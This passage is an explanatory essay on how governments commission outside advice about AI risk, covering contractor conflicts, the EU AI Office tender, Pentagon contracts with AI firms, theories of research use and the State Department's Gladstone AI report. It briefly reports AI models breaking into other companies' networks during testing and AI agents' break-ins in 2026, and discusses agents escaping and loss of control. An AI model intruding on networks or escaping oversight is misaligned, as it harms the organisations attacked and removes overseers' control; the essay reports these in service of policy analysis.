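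But a contractor's distance can also help officials avoid decisions. Critics of congressional commissions say that legislators use them for "blame avoidance", claiming credit for tackling a subject without taking a position on it. A department can use a contractor in the same way. Officials who don't want to take responsibility for a risk can say that they have commissioned a study, which is a fair answer for a year or so.

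A more practical worry is that departments which keep buying expertise never develop their own. JASON's scientists warned the Pentagon in 2017 that to be a "smart buyer" of AI, it needed to fund basic research and keep a group of knowledgeable programme officers. The rules for federally funded research centres similarly require an agency that sets one up to make sure the government has people who can judge its work. The problem is hard to avoid, because the departments that most need outside help with AI are also the least able to tell whether the help is any good.

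A department can buy advice without weakening itself if it keeps enough specialists to challenge the contractor's work. For the International AI Safety Report, Britain's AI Security Institute provided the secretariat and Mila employed the writers, so civil servants who knew the subject were close to the work throughout. This arrangement costs more than paying for a report alone, because the government needs both its own specialists and the contractor.

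Contractors can also create demand for their own services. A firm that warns officials about a new danger is well placed to sell them the first study of it, and that study will usually recommend further research. The contractor may be sincere, since people who spend their careers on a hazard tend to think it deserves more attention. A department with no expertise of its own has trouble adjusting for this tendency.

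However, agencies have good reasons to avoid unfamiliar tasks, so a new hazard may get no attention unless an outsider keeps raising it. Disqualifying whoever noticed the problem first would be unreasonable. A department can instead hold an open competition for the follow-up work, bar the first contractor from writing its requirements, or pay a second organisation to review the first report. The last option is the most useful for AI risk, because there is rarely enough data to show which forecast was right.

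### The dispute over philanthropic money

Private donors can shape advice without signing a government contract. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was helping pay for AI fellows in congressional offices through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. In December it reported that the research organisation RAND had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. Matheny, for whom Allen and Chan had written their study, was by then RAND's president.

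Critics thought the money was steering Washington towards speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. They also suspected that the resulting rules would suit the largest developers, which could most easily afford to comply. Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, another donor to AI safety work, had invested in Anthropic.

RAND still lists Jaan Tallinn among the donors to its division on global and emerging risks, along with Coefficient Giving, the name Open Philanthropy adopted in 2025. RAND also runs a federally funded research centre for Homeland Security. The ban on conflicts of interest applies to that centre, which must be a separate unit within RAND. A reader of a RAND report therefore needs to know which part of RAND wrote it and who paid for it.

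Several replies to the critics are reasonable. Donors paid for research on catastrophic AI risk when few departments would, and money from the AI companies would have created a more direct conflict. Outside funding for policy staff was not new, since scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since 1973. A published list of donors also lets readers take possible bias into account. These replies are less convincing on the choice of subjects. Even a donor who never influences a conclusion decides which questions have well-paid people working on them, and legislators may judge how serious a risk is by how much expert attention it receives. There is also no clear test for bias here, because someone who sincerely believed that AI was extremely dangerous would fund the same work as someone with a worse motive.

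### Contractors for an office that has powers

The European AI Office uses outsiders differently from the State Department because it already has a law to enforce. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the office, evaluate general-purpose models and require their developers to reduce serious risks. The tender was meant to help the office check compliance. Five of its six lots each covered one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; offensive hacking; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. Loss of control therefore had its own budget line, which no American department had given it.

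Bids closed on 25 August 2025, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). Winners were announcing their contracts by February 2026. A group led by the research non-profit FAR.AI won the first lot and is to supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work* (2026) describes the consultancy's part in the lot on risks to society.

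These contractors mostly provide tools and measurements, and the Commission decides what to do with them. If a test shows that a model gives dangerous help with pathogens, the contractor can report this to an office that has authority over the developer. The same small set of specialists serves several governments. SecureBio (2026), the member of FAR.AI's group that will write the biological tests, had already won a contract for similar work from CAISI in Washington. This is efficient, and SecureBio may well be the best choice for both, but the drawback is that if its tests miss something, American and European officials could both miss it.

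In October 2026 the European Commission also published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of how AI companies should divide responsibility for risk among their staff. It interprets a commitment in the EU's code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Companies must assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and checking that it is done properly. They must also provide the people, money, information and computing power those jobs need. The study draws on practice in other safety-critical industries and adds a checklist. Few governments have divided their own responsibility for AI in nearly as much detail.

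### AI companies as the Pentagon's advisers

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes of military AI tools. The companies also agreed to advise the department on the dangers of their future products. This became public in September 2026, when The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) described more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that the outlet had sued to obtain.

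The contracts included "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" on models the companies had not yet released. The stated aim was to help the department avoid a strategic surprise. The companies would also comment on the department's plans for adopting frontier AI, and in return could receive briefings on military operations, threats and future plans.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She said they had so far given little evidence for their forecasts and had favoured risks that served their interests, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether they were fit for the work after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other companies' networks during testing.

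All three kinds of conflict could arise here. The companies have a stake in what they report, their comments on the department's plans could influence what it buys next, and the briefings could give them an advantage over smaller rivals. This doesn't mean anyone broke the rules. The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI, at least, was an "other transaction", a flexible type of deal for prototypes that falls outside the FAR.

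Excluding the companies would be a mistake, though. They know more than anyone about their unreleased models, and a department that refused to hear from them would learn about new capabilities late. Khlaaf proposed relying on independent assessment. The department would need assessors who could examine the models directly, since an outside expert working only from a company's forecast would miss whatever the forecast missed. CAISI is one candidate, but its annual budget is a twentieth of the maximum value of any one of the four contracts.

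## How a report can affect a decision, and how to tell whether it did

Officials can use a contractor's report to make a decision, absorb its ideas without deciding anything, or cite it to support a choice they have already made. These uses are hard to tell apart from outside, because in every case the report is published and officials later speak well of it.

### Three uses of a report

The usual distinction between kinds of research use owes most to Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who spent decades studying how governments use research. The National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) sets out her definitions. In instrumental use, officials apply research directly to a decision. In conceptual use, research changes how they think about a problem or its possible solutions. Weiss called the use of evidence to support or attack a proposal "tactical", while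 other scholars speak of "symbolic" use. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) credits that term to Karin Knorr, who described two forms of symbolic use in 1977. Officials may announce a study to look busy while they postpone action, or use data to defend a decision they made for other reasons.

The Robb-Silberman Commission's 2005 report on why American agencies had wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction is an example of instrumental use. The political scientist Jordan Tama describes two of its recommendations in *Terrorism and National Security Reform*. One was to create a national security branch in the FBI, which the FBI's director opposed. The other was to create a national security division in the Justice Department, which officials there disagreed about. President George W. Bush endorsed both recommendations, and both offices existed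 within a year.

Such direct effects are uncommon. In her 1987 address *Evaluation for Decisions*, Weiss said that researchers had been writing for a "benevolent despot" who would read their findings and carry them out. In practice, many offices take small steps that rule out some options, and people recognise the result as a decision only afterwards. She concluded that a single study rarely changes the programme it examines. But ideas from many studies reach officials through their staff, the press, interest groups and commissions, and gradually change what officials take for granted.

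Weiss later studied a case of this slow, conceptual kind. D.A.R.E. was a popular American programme in which police officers visited schools to teach children to refuse drugs. Evaluations found that children who took part were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Weiss interviewed decision-makers in 16 school districts, according to *Evaluation's Impact*, MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on a talk she gave. Some districts kept the programme because they valued the contact between children and the police. But about eight years after the first evaluations, many had cut it back or dropped it. Decision-makers had apparently absorbed the research by then, but people had also stopped treating teenage drug use as a crisis, so the change can't be attributed to the evaluations alone.

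Conceptual use isn't always an improvement. Weiss warned that findings become oversimplified as they spread, and that the result may be "endarkenment" instead of enlightenment.

### Reports as a source of legitimacy

In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (2008), Christina Boswell divides the symbolic use of expert knowledge into two functions. Knowledge has a legitimizing function when an organisation gains credibility, and a stronger claim to money or jurisdiction, because others see it relying on experts. Knowledge has a substantiating function when it lends authority to a particular policy that others oppose.

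If outsiders judge an organisation by its practical results, Boswell expects it to use knowledge instrumentally. If they judge it by its statements and formal decisions, it has more reason to use knowledge as a source of legitimacy. Any organisation may also use research to support its preferred policy, especially when the policy is disputed and the opponents accept expert evidence as a way to settle the matter.

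Her example is the European Migration Network, which the European Commission's justice department set up in 2002, officially to supply research that would improve policy. She interviewed nine officials, surveyed ten and watched three of the network's meetings. One study, on how countries receive asylum seekers, came out after the relevant EU law was in force. Few of the department's staff knew about the network's work, and those drafting policy got their information elsewhere. Meanwhile, the Commission printed large numbers of glossy brochures about the network and sent them to members of the European Parliament. Senior officials also hoped that studies on sensitive subjects would get national governments used to discussing them.

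Boswell chose a department that was especially likely to use knowledge symbolically, so her case shows that this happens but not how often. Her theory suggests that a department with no power over AI developers has more reason than a regulator to value a report for the credibility it brings, because the department can't show that it has made their models safer.

Symbolic use can still change what a government does. *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a published debate over Tama's book, discusses the Long Commission of 1983, which investigated the bombing of a US Marine barracks in Lebanon. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had sponsored the commission and already opposed the American intervention there. Former officials told Tama that the report strengthened Weinberger's position and hastened President Reagan's decision to withdraw. Weinberger used the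 report to support a view he already held, but it may have given Reagan a reason to act.

The categories therefore describe how a particular person used a report, and one report can fall into all three. Even the officials involved may not be able to say which category applied to them.

### Waiting for a policy window

A report may have no visible effect for years and then suddenly matter. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three largely independent streams: the problems that have caught officials' attention, the proposals that specialists have developed, and politics, including elections, the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when the three meet, at a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster or a new government can open a window, but it soon closes, so advocates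 need to have a proposal ready.

In January 2001, for example, the Hart-Rudman Commission warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years, and it proposed a homeland security agency. According to Tama (2011), in *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels*, the press barely covered the report and the new Bush administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September that year, Senator Joseph Lieberman, who had not been especially interested in the proposal before, became its main champion, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002.

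In this case the commission had supplied a new idea, but commissions more often revive old ones. Proposals for a single director of national intelligence go back at least to 1971, but the idea gained political momentum only after the 9/11 Commission recommended it unanimously in 2004. Even then, the final law gave the director less control over budgets and staff than the commission wanted, because many legislators shared the Defense Department's objections.

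Kingdon's theory is a reason not to dismiss a report after one year without visible effect. It also gives anyone whose report went unused an easy excuse, since they can always say that the right moment has not yet come. To make that excuse plausible, they would need to show that someone in government still knows the proposal and could take it up quickly.

### How a recommendation moves through the White House

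Even when a policy window is open, a recommendation that involves several US departments has to get through the interagency process. Dean Ball, the main drafter of the 2025 AI Action Plan, described this process in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave after leaving the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that year.

Suppose a commissioned study recommends that AI developers report to the government whenever one of their agents escapes. Somebody in the White House or a department first has to adopt the idea. Ball thought the White House was a poor place to develop new policy because everything there happens so quickly. He said people have to arrive with their ideas "fully baked", and he had done most of the research behind the plan before he took the job. He also limited the plan's recommendations to steps that agencies could take with their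 existing legal powers and money. Under that limit, a recommendation for mandatory reporting that didn't identify a law allowing it would probably be rejected or turned into a request for voluntary reports.

The official who adopts the idea then writes a draft, which people in Washington call "holding the pen". Every agency with a stake in the subject ("equities") can comment on the draft. The drafter has a lot of power, because he or she usually decides when two agencies want opposite changes. But each agency must approve the draft, a step known as clearance. An agency that dislikes the reporting proposal can call it unfeasible, ask for weaker wording or keep sending comments until the official moves on to something else.

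Ball tried to limit these opportunities. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it and others under the same objective, and asked it to clear only its own. This led to between 20 and 40 small negotiations at once, and agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute. He also used AI to predict agencies' objections before he met their staff. The draft was mostly finished by late April 2025, and he spent about two and a half months working through it with the agencies.

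He could do this because the plan used "should" and never "shall" in its recommendations to agencies. The executive orders that accompanied it went through a formal interagency process, which he said was faster than under earlier administrations. Softer wording makes clearance easier, but an agency can then ignore the recommendation without disobeying anyone.

Ball said officials sometimes classify a discussion to reduce the number of people who can attend. Those excluded can't comment, and they could include the office that commissioned the study.

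The proposal can also stall during implementation. In Ball's experience, agencies carry out the parts of executive orders that have deadlines, and an event where the president will speak works even better than a deadline. If an agency still does nothing, the White House staff need "top cover", which in practice means calling the president's chief of staff. The chief of staff has little attention to spare, since Ball put that person's planning horizon at about ten days. A cabinet secretary who insists on approving everything personally can cause a similar delay without opposing the policy.

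Ball was describing his own success in an administration he admired, and the president had personally ordered the plan. A recommendation from a contractor to one office in the State Department would start with much less support. It would need a drafter and, if an agency resisted, someone senior enough to overrule that agency.

### What national security commissions achieved

Commissions face the same obstacles. Tama wanted to know whether the usual view of them, as a way of appearing to act, was correct.

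Tama studied all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. To qualify, a panel had to be temporary and purely advisory, include at least one private citizen and have no more than four years to produce its final report. He measured influence in two ways. He checked whether the government had adopted the main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also interviewed 209 commission members, staff and officials, and asked them to rate a commission's effect on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large).

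The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on the assignment of women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33. In his book's last chapter, *Implications and the Effort to End the Iraq War* (2011), Tama reports that statistical tests linked three conditions to greater influence:

- A crisis had led to the commission's creation.
- The executive branch, and not Congress, had set it up.
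- It had a narrow mandate.

Commissions that tried to advance an agenda without a crisis seldom changed much. In Tama's case studies, unanimous reports and members who kept lobbying after publication also seemed to help. These patterns are not strict rules. Congress created the 9/11 Commission and gave it a broad mandate, but the commission followed a crisis, reached unanimous conclusions and campaigned for them at length.

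One reviewer in the roundtable, Loch Johnson, questioned the ratings. He pointed out that the Bremer Commission on terrorism scored 3.08 even though the government adopted none of its main recommendations in the following year and a half. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, but Johnson thought it had led to many quiet improvements inside the agencies. He was not neutral, having worked for Aspin-Brown, but he was right that the scores are based on few interviews, between two and twenty per commission, with a median of six. Tama replied that officials would have considered behind-the-scenes effects in their ratings.

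Amy Zegart, another political scientist, reached a much bleaker conclusion about a smaller field. Zegart (2007) spent two years tracing every recommendation for intelligence reform in 12 unclassified studies from 1991 to 2001, including commissions, government reviews and think tank reports. Of the 340 recommendations, 268 (79%) led to no action, and agencies fully implemented only 35. She told KPBS (2010) that commissions were "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" but had "tremendous political value", which is close to Boswell's account of symbolic use.

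Tama's and Zegart's findings are more compatible than they look. Tama counted a commission as influential if the government adopted its main proposals, even if the reforms later went badly, while Zegart asked whether agencies had carried out the proposals. She also studied a decade without a major crisis to push intelligence reform, so Tama's theory would have predicted little change. Adoption is a fair measure of what a commission can control, but Zegart's standard is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether a report made anyone safer.

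AI reports may do worse on either measure. Most of Tama's crisis commissions could point to an attack or an intelligence failure that had already happened, while reports on loss of control have mainly had to describe something that might happen. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 have made those descriptions easier to believe, though they caused far less public alarm than a major terrorist attack would.

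### Did departments follow the AI Bill of Rights?

Counting adopted recommendations can also mislead, because departments may do what a report suggests for other reasons. A study of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* addresses this problem. The White House science office published the Blueprint in October 2022, setting out five principles: safe and effective systems, protection against algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative. Officials wrote the Blueprint themselves rather than commissioning it, but like a commissioned report, it was non-binding.

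A year later, Lage, Pruitt and Arnold (2024), in *Who Followed the Blueprint?*, searched the public records of all 15 federal departments for documents that named the Blueprint and for work that matched its principles. They then checked whether that work had started before the Blueprint or had another likely cause.

Only five departments (Commerce, Labor, State, Treasury and Veterans Affairs) had mentioned the Blueprint by name. Twelve had done something in line with at least one of its principles, but this is weak evidence of influence because much of the activity had begun before the Blueprint was published in October 2022. For instance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 but had started the project in July 2021. The Defense Department had received principles for ethical AI in 2019.

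Departments also had other reasons to act on AI. A December 2020 executive order already required agencies to use trustworthy AI, and departments must comply with executive orders but not with white papers. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the Blueprint came out, and public concern about AI rose sharply. Lage and colleagues concluded that the Blueprint's effect on departments in its first year was limited or non-existent.

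Their evidence better supports the conclusion that influence was hard to find than that it was absent. They did not interview officials, and they left out independent agencies and most of the departments' smaller offices. As they acknowledge, an official who borrows from an advisory document has no reason to say so in a public record. Conceptual use would be especially easy to miss. Still, their comparison with earlier work is a useful caution against crediting a report with every policy that followed it.

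### Four questions to ask about a claim of influence

The same method works for other reports. A reader who sees a claim that a report changed policy can ask four questions about the decision.

1. **Did the decision come after the report?** The date of publication may be the wrong one to use, because officials often see drafts and briefings months earlier. If they had settled the decision before any of these, the report can't have caused it, though it may have helped them defend it.
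2. **Was the decision already under way?** Earlier drafts, budget requests, bills and executive orders can show this. A report may still have changed a project's scope or speed, but that is a smaller claim.
3. **Do officials or documents cite the report?** A citation that links a specific recommendation to a specific action is worth much more than general praise. Unusual wording or an odd numerical threshold that appears in both texts can also be evidence. Citations are easiest to find for symbolic use, where officials want people to notice the report, and hardest to find for conceptual use.
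4. **Would it probably have happened anyway?** This is the hardest question, since nobody can observe what officials would have done without the report. It helps to look for other causes, such as a crisis or a legal deadline, and to see whether similar departments or governments acted without a comparable report. Strong opposition that officials overcame after the report is evidence in its favour.

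The table applies these questions to three decisions.

| Question | Treasury appoints a Responsible AI Official, after the Blueprint | The FBI gets a national security branch, after Robb-Silberman | Congress creates the Department of Homeland Security, after Hart-Rudman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it come after? | Yes, by two months | Yes, within a year | Yes, in the following year |
| Was it under way? | Yes, under the 2020 executive order | Probably not, since the FBI's director opposed it | The administration had largely ignored the idea |
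| Is there a documented link? | Treasury tied the post to the executive order | The president endorsed the recommendation | Lieberman took up the commission's proposal |
| Would it have happened anyway? | Almost certainly | Probably not in that form | Some reorganisation was likely after the attacks, but perhaps not a new department |

The Blueprint deserves little or no credit for the Treasury appointment. There is a strong case that Robb-Silberman led to the FBI's new branch. The case for Hart-Rudman is weaker, because the attacks created the demand for reform and the commission mainly influenced how Congress responded.

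## The State Department's commission to Gladstone AI

The State Department hired Gladstone AI to help determine whether one of its bureaus should add AI to the dangers it monitored, which was a fairly small decision. About fifteen months later, the firm gave the department a plan for a new licensing agency, an international treaty and legal limits on how much computing power developers could use to train a model. When Time asked what the bureau had decided, the department did not reply.

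### From the first briefings to the contract

Before they worked on AI risk, Jeremie and Edouard Harris ran an AI company that had gone through Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up programme then headed by Sam Altman, who later led OpenAI. In 2020 OpenAI's language model GPT-3 convinced them that developers could keep making AI more capable mainly by making models larger. They soon left their company and spent a year researching safety and briefing senior security officials in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*.

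Jeremie Harris said in GZERO's interview *Avoiding extinction* that their audiences ranged from cabinet secretaries to working-level staff. He told VentureBeat that before ChatGPT came out, policymakers consistently took the danger seriously but were unsure what to do about it, and many concluded that it was another team or department's job.

Late in 2021 the brothers reached the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works to stop the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Teams there had an interagency mandate to address risks from emerging technologies, so AI was at least close to their existing work. By Jeremie Harris's account, Gladstone "happened upon" the team that understood why larger models mattered. The firm had already briefed people senior enough to send it there, but they did not know which office was the right one.

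In October 2020, the bureau's head at the time, Christopher Ford, said that the department needed full-time specialists in the security problems of fast-moving technologies, starting with AI and machine learning, according to the Arms Control Association. Ford was explaining a plan for a separate bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technologies. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo approved the plan less than two weeks before he left office (U.S. State Department, *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau*, 2021). The Biden administration did not go ahead with it and instead opened a bureau for cyber diplomacy in 2022.

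Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who ran Gladstone at the time, gave briefings to the nonproliferation bureau. After these briefings, in October 2022, the bureau published a tender for a report to inform its decision about AI. Gladstone, which had four people, won the $250,000 contract in November. The bureau therefore paid the firm that had warned it of a danger to assess how serious the danger was, though few other firms would have known enough to do the work in 2022.

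Harris and colleagues wrote a survey of AI technology in 2023 and spent thirteen months developing the plan. They spoke with more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud computing companies, safety organisations and the leading AI laboratories. They also held workshops where weapons experts from across the US government looked for flaws in their analysis and recommendations. They delivered the plan on 26 February 2024, and the public first heard of it on 11 March. Time reported that it was 247 pages long, while Gladstone later said 280, so more than one version may have circulated.

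beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes Gladstone describing its work as the first assessment of the security risks from weaponized AI and from AI that does not act as its developers intend. The claim is true only in a narrow sense. American security agencies had already bought advice on advanced AI from JASON and Harvard's Belfer Center by 2017, though neither study set out a plan for the whole government.

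### Who would do what under the plan

The plan has five "lines of effort", which fall to different parts of government. Only the last, on international agreements, is mainly work for the State Department.

For the first one to three years, the executive branch would run interim safeguards. An AI Observatory would monitor the most advanced AI, evaluate threats and share its findings across the government. Developers would have to follow mandatory safety and security rules, and an interagency AI Safety Task Force would coordinate and oversee them. The government would also control exports of chips and other parts of the AI supply chain.

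The executive summary does not name a department to house the observatory or lead the task force, and Harris and colleagues say that existing offices might take over some of the new functions. This flexibility probably made rival agencies less likely to object to the plan. But it also left no one clearly responsible for the risk during the interim period, when Harris and colleagues already considered the danger urgent.

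The legal basis for the interim rules was also uncertain. In *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the report listed four laws that might let the president impose the rules, including the Defense Production Act, but warned that these laws might not apply. The fallback was to ask companies to comply voluntarily. Mowshowitz doubted that the major developers would agree to a pause without much stronger evidence that they needed one.

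Two further lines of effort would build up the government's own abilities. One would prepare for emergencies by training officials, drawing up contingency plans and agreeing on a list of warning signs. The other would fund technical standards and research on alignment, or how to make AI systems act as their developers intend.

The most ambitious domestic proposals called on Congress to create a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA), which would write rules and license the development and release of advanced models, and to set civil and criminal penalties. In an emergency, the government could suspend a licence, order a company to stop using certain capabilities or declare a general moratorium. Companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified. FAISA is the closest thing in the plan to a risk owner, because it could make a developer change its plans and Congress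 could question its head about failures.

Under the plan, American diplomats would build international agreement about catastrophic risks and then write safeguards into international law. An International AI Agency would check that countries complied, and a separate arrangement with allies would limit the spread of advanced chips and other supplies. Mowshowitz thought the plan did not explain why China would join or how the system would work without it. Jeremie Harris told GZERO that safeguards built into chips could help countries verify a treaty. This would address cheating by members but not a refusal to join.

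### How the compute thresholds work

FAISA's licensing system would be based on compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers would need permission to train a model above one threshold, and training above a higher one would be illegal. Compute is a rough measure of danger, but an agency can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model.

The full report illustrates this with four tiers, which Mowshowitz lists. Tier 2 starts at 10²³ operations, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A Tier 2 model would move up to Tier 3 if it scored 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. The report treats a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, as an irreversible event that could significantly threaten national security. It considers Tier 4 models too dangerous to build for now because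 of the risk of losing control.

By one estimate, OpenAI had used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which was already on the market. On that figure, the example limit would have put GPT-4 in the forbidden tier. Time, however, described the limit as just above GPT-4's level. OpenAI had not published the true figure, and an error of about a factor of two in the estimate would explain the difference.

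Gladstone AI derived its example from what it called the AI breakout timeline, the time someone would need to train from scratch a system equal to the current best. The timeline is *T* = *C*/*R*, where *C* is the number of operations the training takes and *R* is the number of useful operations the person's chips perform each second. The example aims for a timeline of at least 18 months to match GPT-4 under worst-case assumptions. With the estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, an 18-month timeline limits *R* to about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 1,100 chips would reach that limit if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for the best chips of 2024.

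This arithmetic shows why Gladstone put so much weight on controlling chips, and also why those controls would weaken as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halve the operations that training requires, the same 1,100 chips need nine months instead of 18. The regulator would have to keep lowering the thresholds to maintain the same level of protection. Gladstone recognised this and suggested that the agency might explore blocking publication of research that makes training more efficient, but conceded that such a ban could harm the American AI industry and prove unworkable.

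Mowshowitz supported the structure but thought the numbers far too low. He would have started Tier 3 at 10²⁵ or, more practically, 10²⁶, and he did not think a ban on training below 10²⁷ was realistic. Gladstone AI replied that all the numbers were "solely examples and not actual recommendations". It had wanted to show how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, because any fixed figure would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that readers would treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He was probably right, since readers can react to a ban on GPT-4 much more easily than to a method for setting thresholds.

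### Objections and the authors' replies

Mowshowitz already shared most of Gladstone AI's fears, which makes his doubts about its evidence more convincing. The report relied on remarks from three people out of about 200 to show that the laboratories lacked defences against loss of control. A sceptic could fairly assume that these were the three most worried people Gladstone AI had spoken to. Mowshowitz wanted statistics, such as the share of interviewees who thought their own laboratory was unprepared.

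Some of the figures reported in the press had similar problems. Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, published by CNN, reported that Gladstone AI had asked experts at the laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and that the answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Gladstone AI warned that these estimates were informal and probably biased. The question was also vague, because an election result can have global and irreversible effects. No AI catastrophe occurred in 2024, which is modest evidence against the 20% estimate but little evidence about the 4% one.

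Jeremie Harris told GZERO that the team had sought out every important group with informed opinions. Its interviewees included laboratory executives, sceptics about AI risk, worried researchers, academics and firms that audit AI systems. This range is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that the team talked only to people who agreed with it, but it does not show how many of the 200 interviewees shared the quoted views.

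David Bader, who directs a data science institute at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" around AI but also many real threats.

In response to a summary of the proposal to outlaw large training runs, Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt it. American policy at the time used compute thresholds only to decide which developers had to report to the government, and he expected this to continue unless there was an outside shock. The Harris brothers accepted that many people in the industry would find their recommendations too zealous. Jeremie argued that a catastrophe could shut down AI research for everyone, so safeguards would protect the industry too.

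Allen's forecast has held up. The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were a mild shock of the kind he had in mind, and the administration responded with voluntary agreements. Bipartisan legislation has raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous AI systems, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, but Congress has not passed such a law.

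The report also proposed banning developers from publishing the weights of powerful models, with possible prison sentences. Allen sympathized with the worry behind the ban but asked whether open-source developers would move to Europe. Edouard Harris called it "an extremely challenging recommendation to make" and said the team had spent a long time looking for alternatives. He argued that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards once they have its weights, and that the developer can never take the weights back. Harris was right that publication is irreversible, but Allen's doubt was also reasonable, because an American ban would not have stopped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek from releasing their weights.

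Mowshowitz also thought the report left out the best arguments against regulation. Governments often regulate badly, and the law Congress passes may look very different from the proposal. Large companies may also use the new rules against smaller rivals. He still favoured acting because he thought the danger was too great to wait, but a plan centred on a powerful new agency needed to address these problems.

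The remaining objection concerned the authors' interests. Beall had left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. The PAC launched on the day the report became public. It aimed to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and to get legislation passed by the end of that year. It had a goal of raising millions of dollars but did not disclose how much donors had promised. This does not show that Beall bent the analysis to suit the PAC, but the timing made it easy for opponents to portray a government-funded assessment as the start of a political campaign.

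Gladstone defended its independence by saying that it earned most of its revenue from government and deliberately took no money from venture capitalists or donors (Gladstone AI, 2024). It therefore avoided the dispute over philanthropic money that had surrounded RAND. However, Gladstone also sold AI training to officials, and its plan recommended that the government invest heavily in educating officials about AI.

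### What the department and the firm did next

A State Department official confirmed to CNN that the department had commissioned the report but stressed that it did not represent the government's views. The White House responded by pointing to Biden's executive order of October 2023 and urging Congress to pass bipartisan legislation on AI risks.

In April 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a reorganisation of the department that superseded the question in the tender. He planned to cut about 15% of its domestic workforce and close 132 offices, according to Defense One (2025). The nonproliferation bureau became part of a combined Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation. Rubio assigned cybersecurity and the proliferation of AI to a new Bureau of Emerging Threats in the same wing of the department, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

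The department said little about the new bureau until its formal launch in March 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. The bureau has five offices and also covers attacks on critical infrastructure, threats in space and the misuse of quantum computing, according to Security Today's *State Department Launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* (2026). Officials told ABC News that it would focus on China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and foreign terrorist groups (*State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*).

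The department now has a bureau with AI in its remit, though not the one that hired Gladstone. That remit covers the half of Gladstone's report about weaponization, but only where the attacker is foreign. An AI system that escaped from an American laboratory without an adversary's help would not clearly fall within it, and the bureau has no authority over the laboratory.

The reorganisation also affected the existing cyber bureau, whose head had reported to the deputy secretary of state. It was to move into the department's economic wing, where hard security issues would probably get less attention, Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, told Cybersecurity Dive. A cyberattack that uses AI could now concern both bureaus, which report to different under secretaries.

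In June 2024 Gladstone published a guide for Congress that condensed the State Department plan into requests for licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. Gladstone asked legislators to require developers to show that a model would be safe before building it, rather than testing it afterwards. It also asked for separate licences for developers, hardware suppliers and data centre companies.

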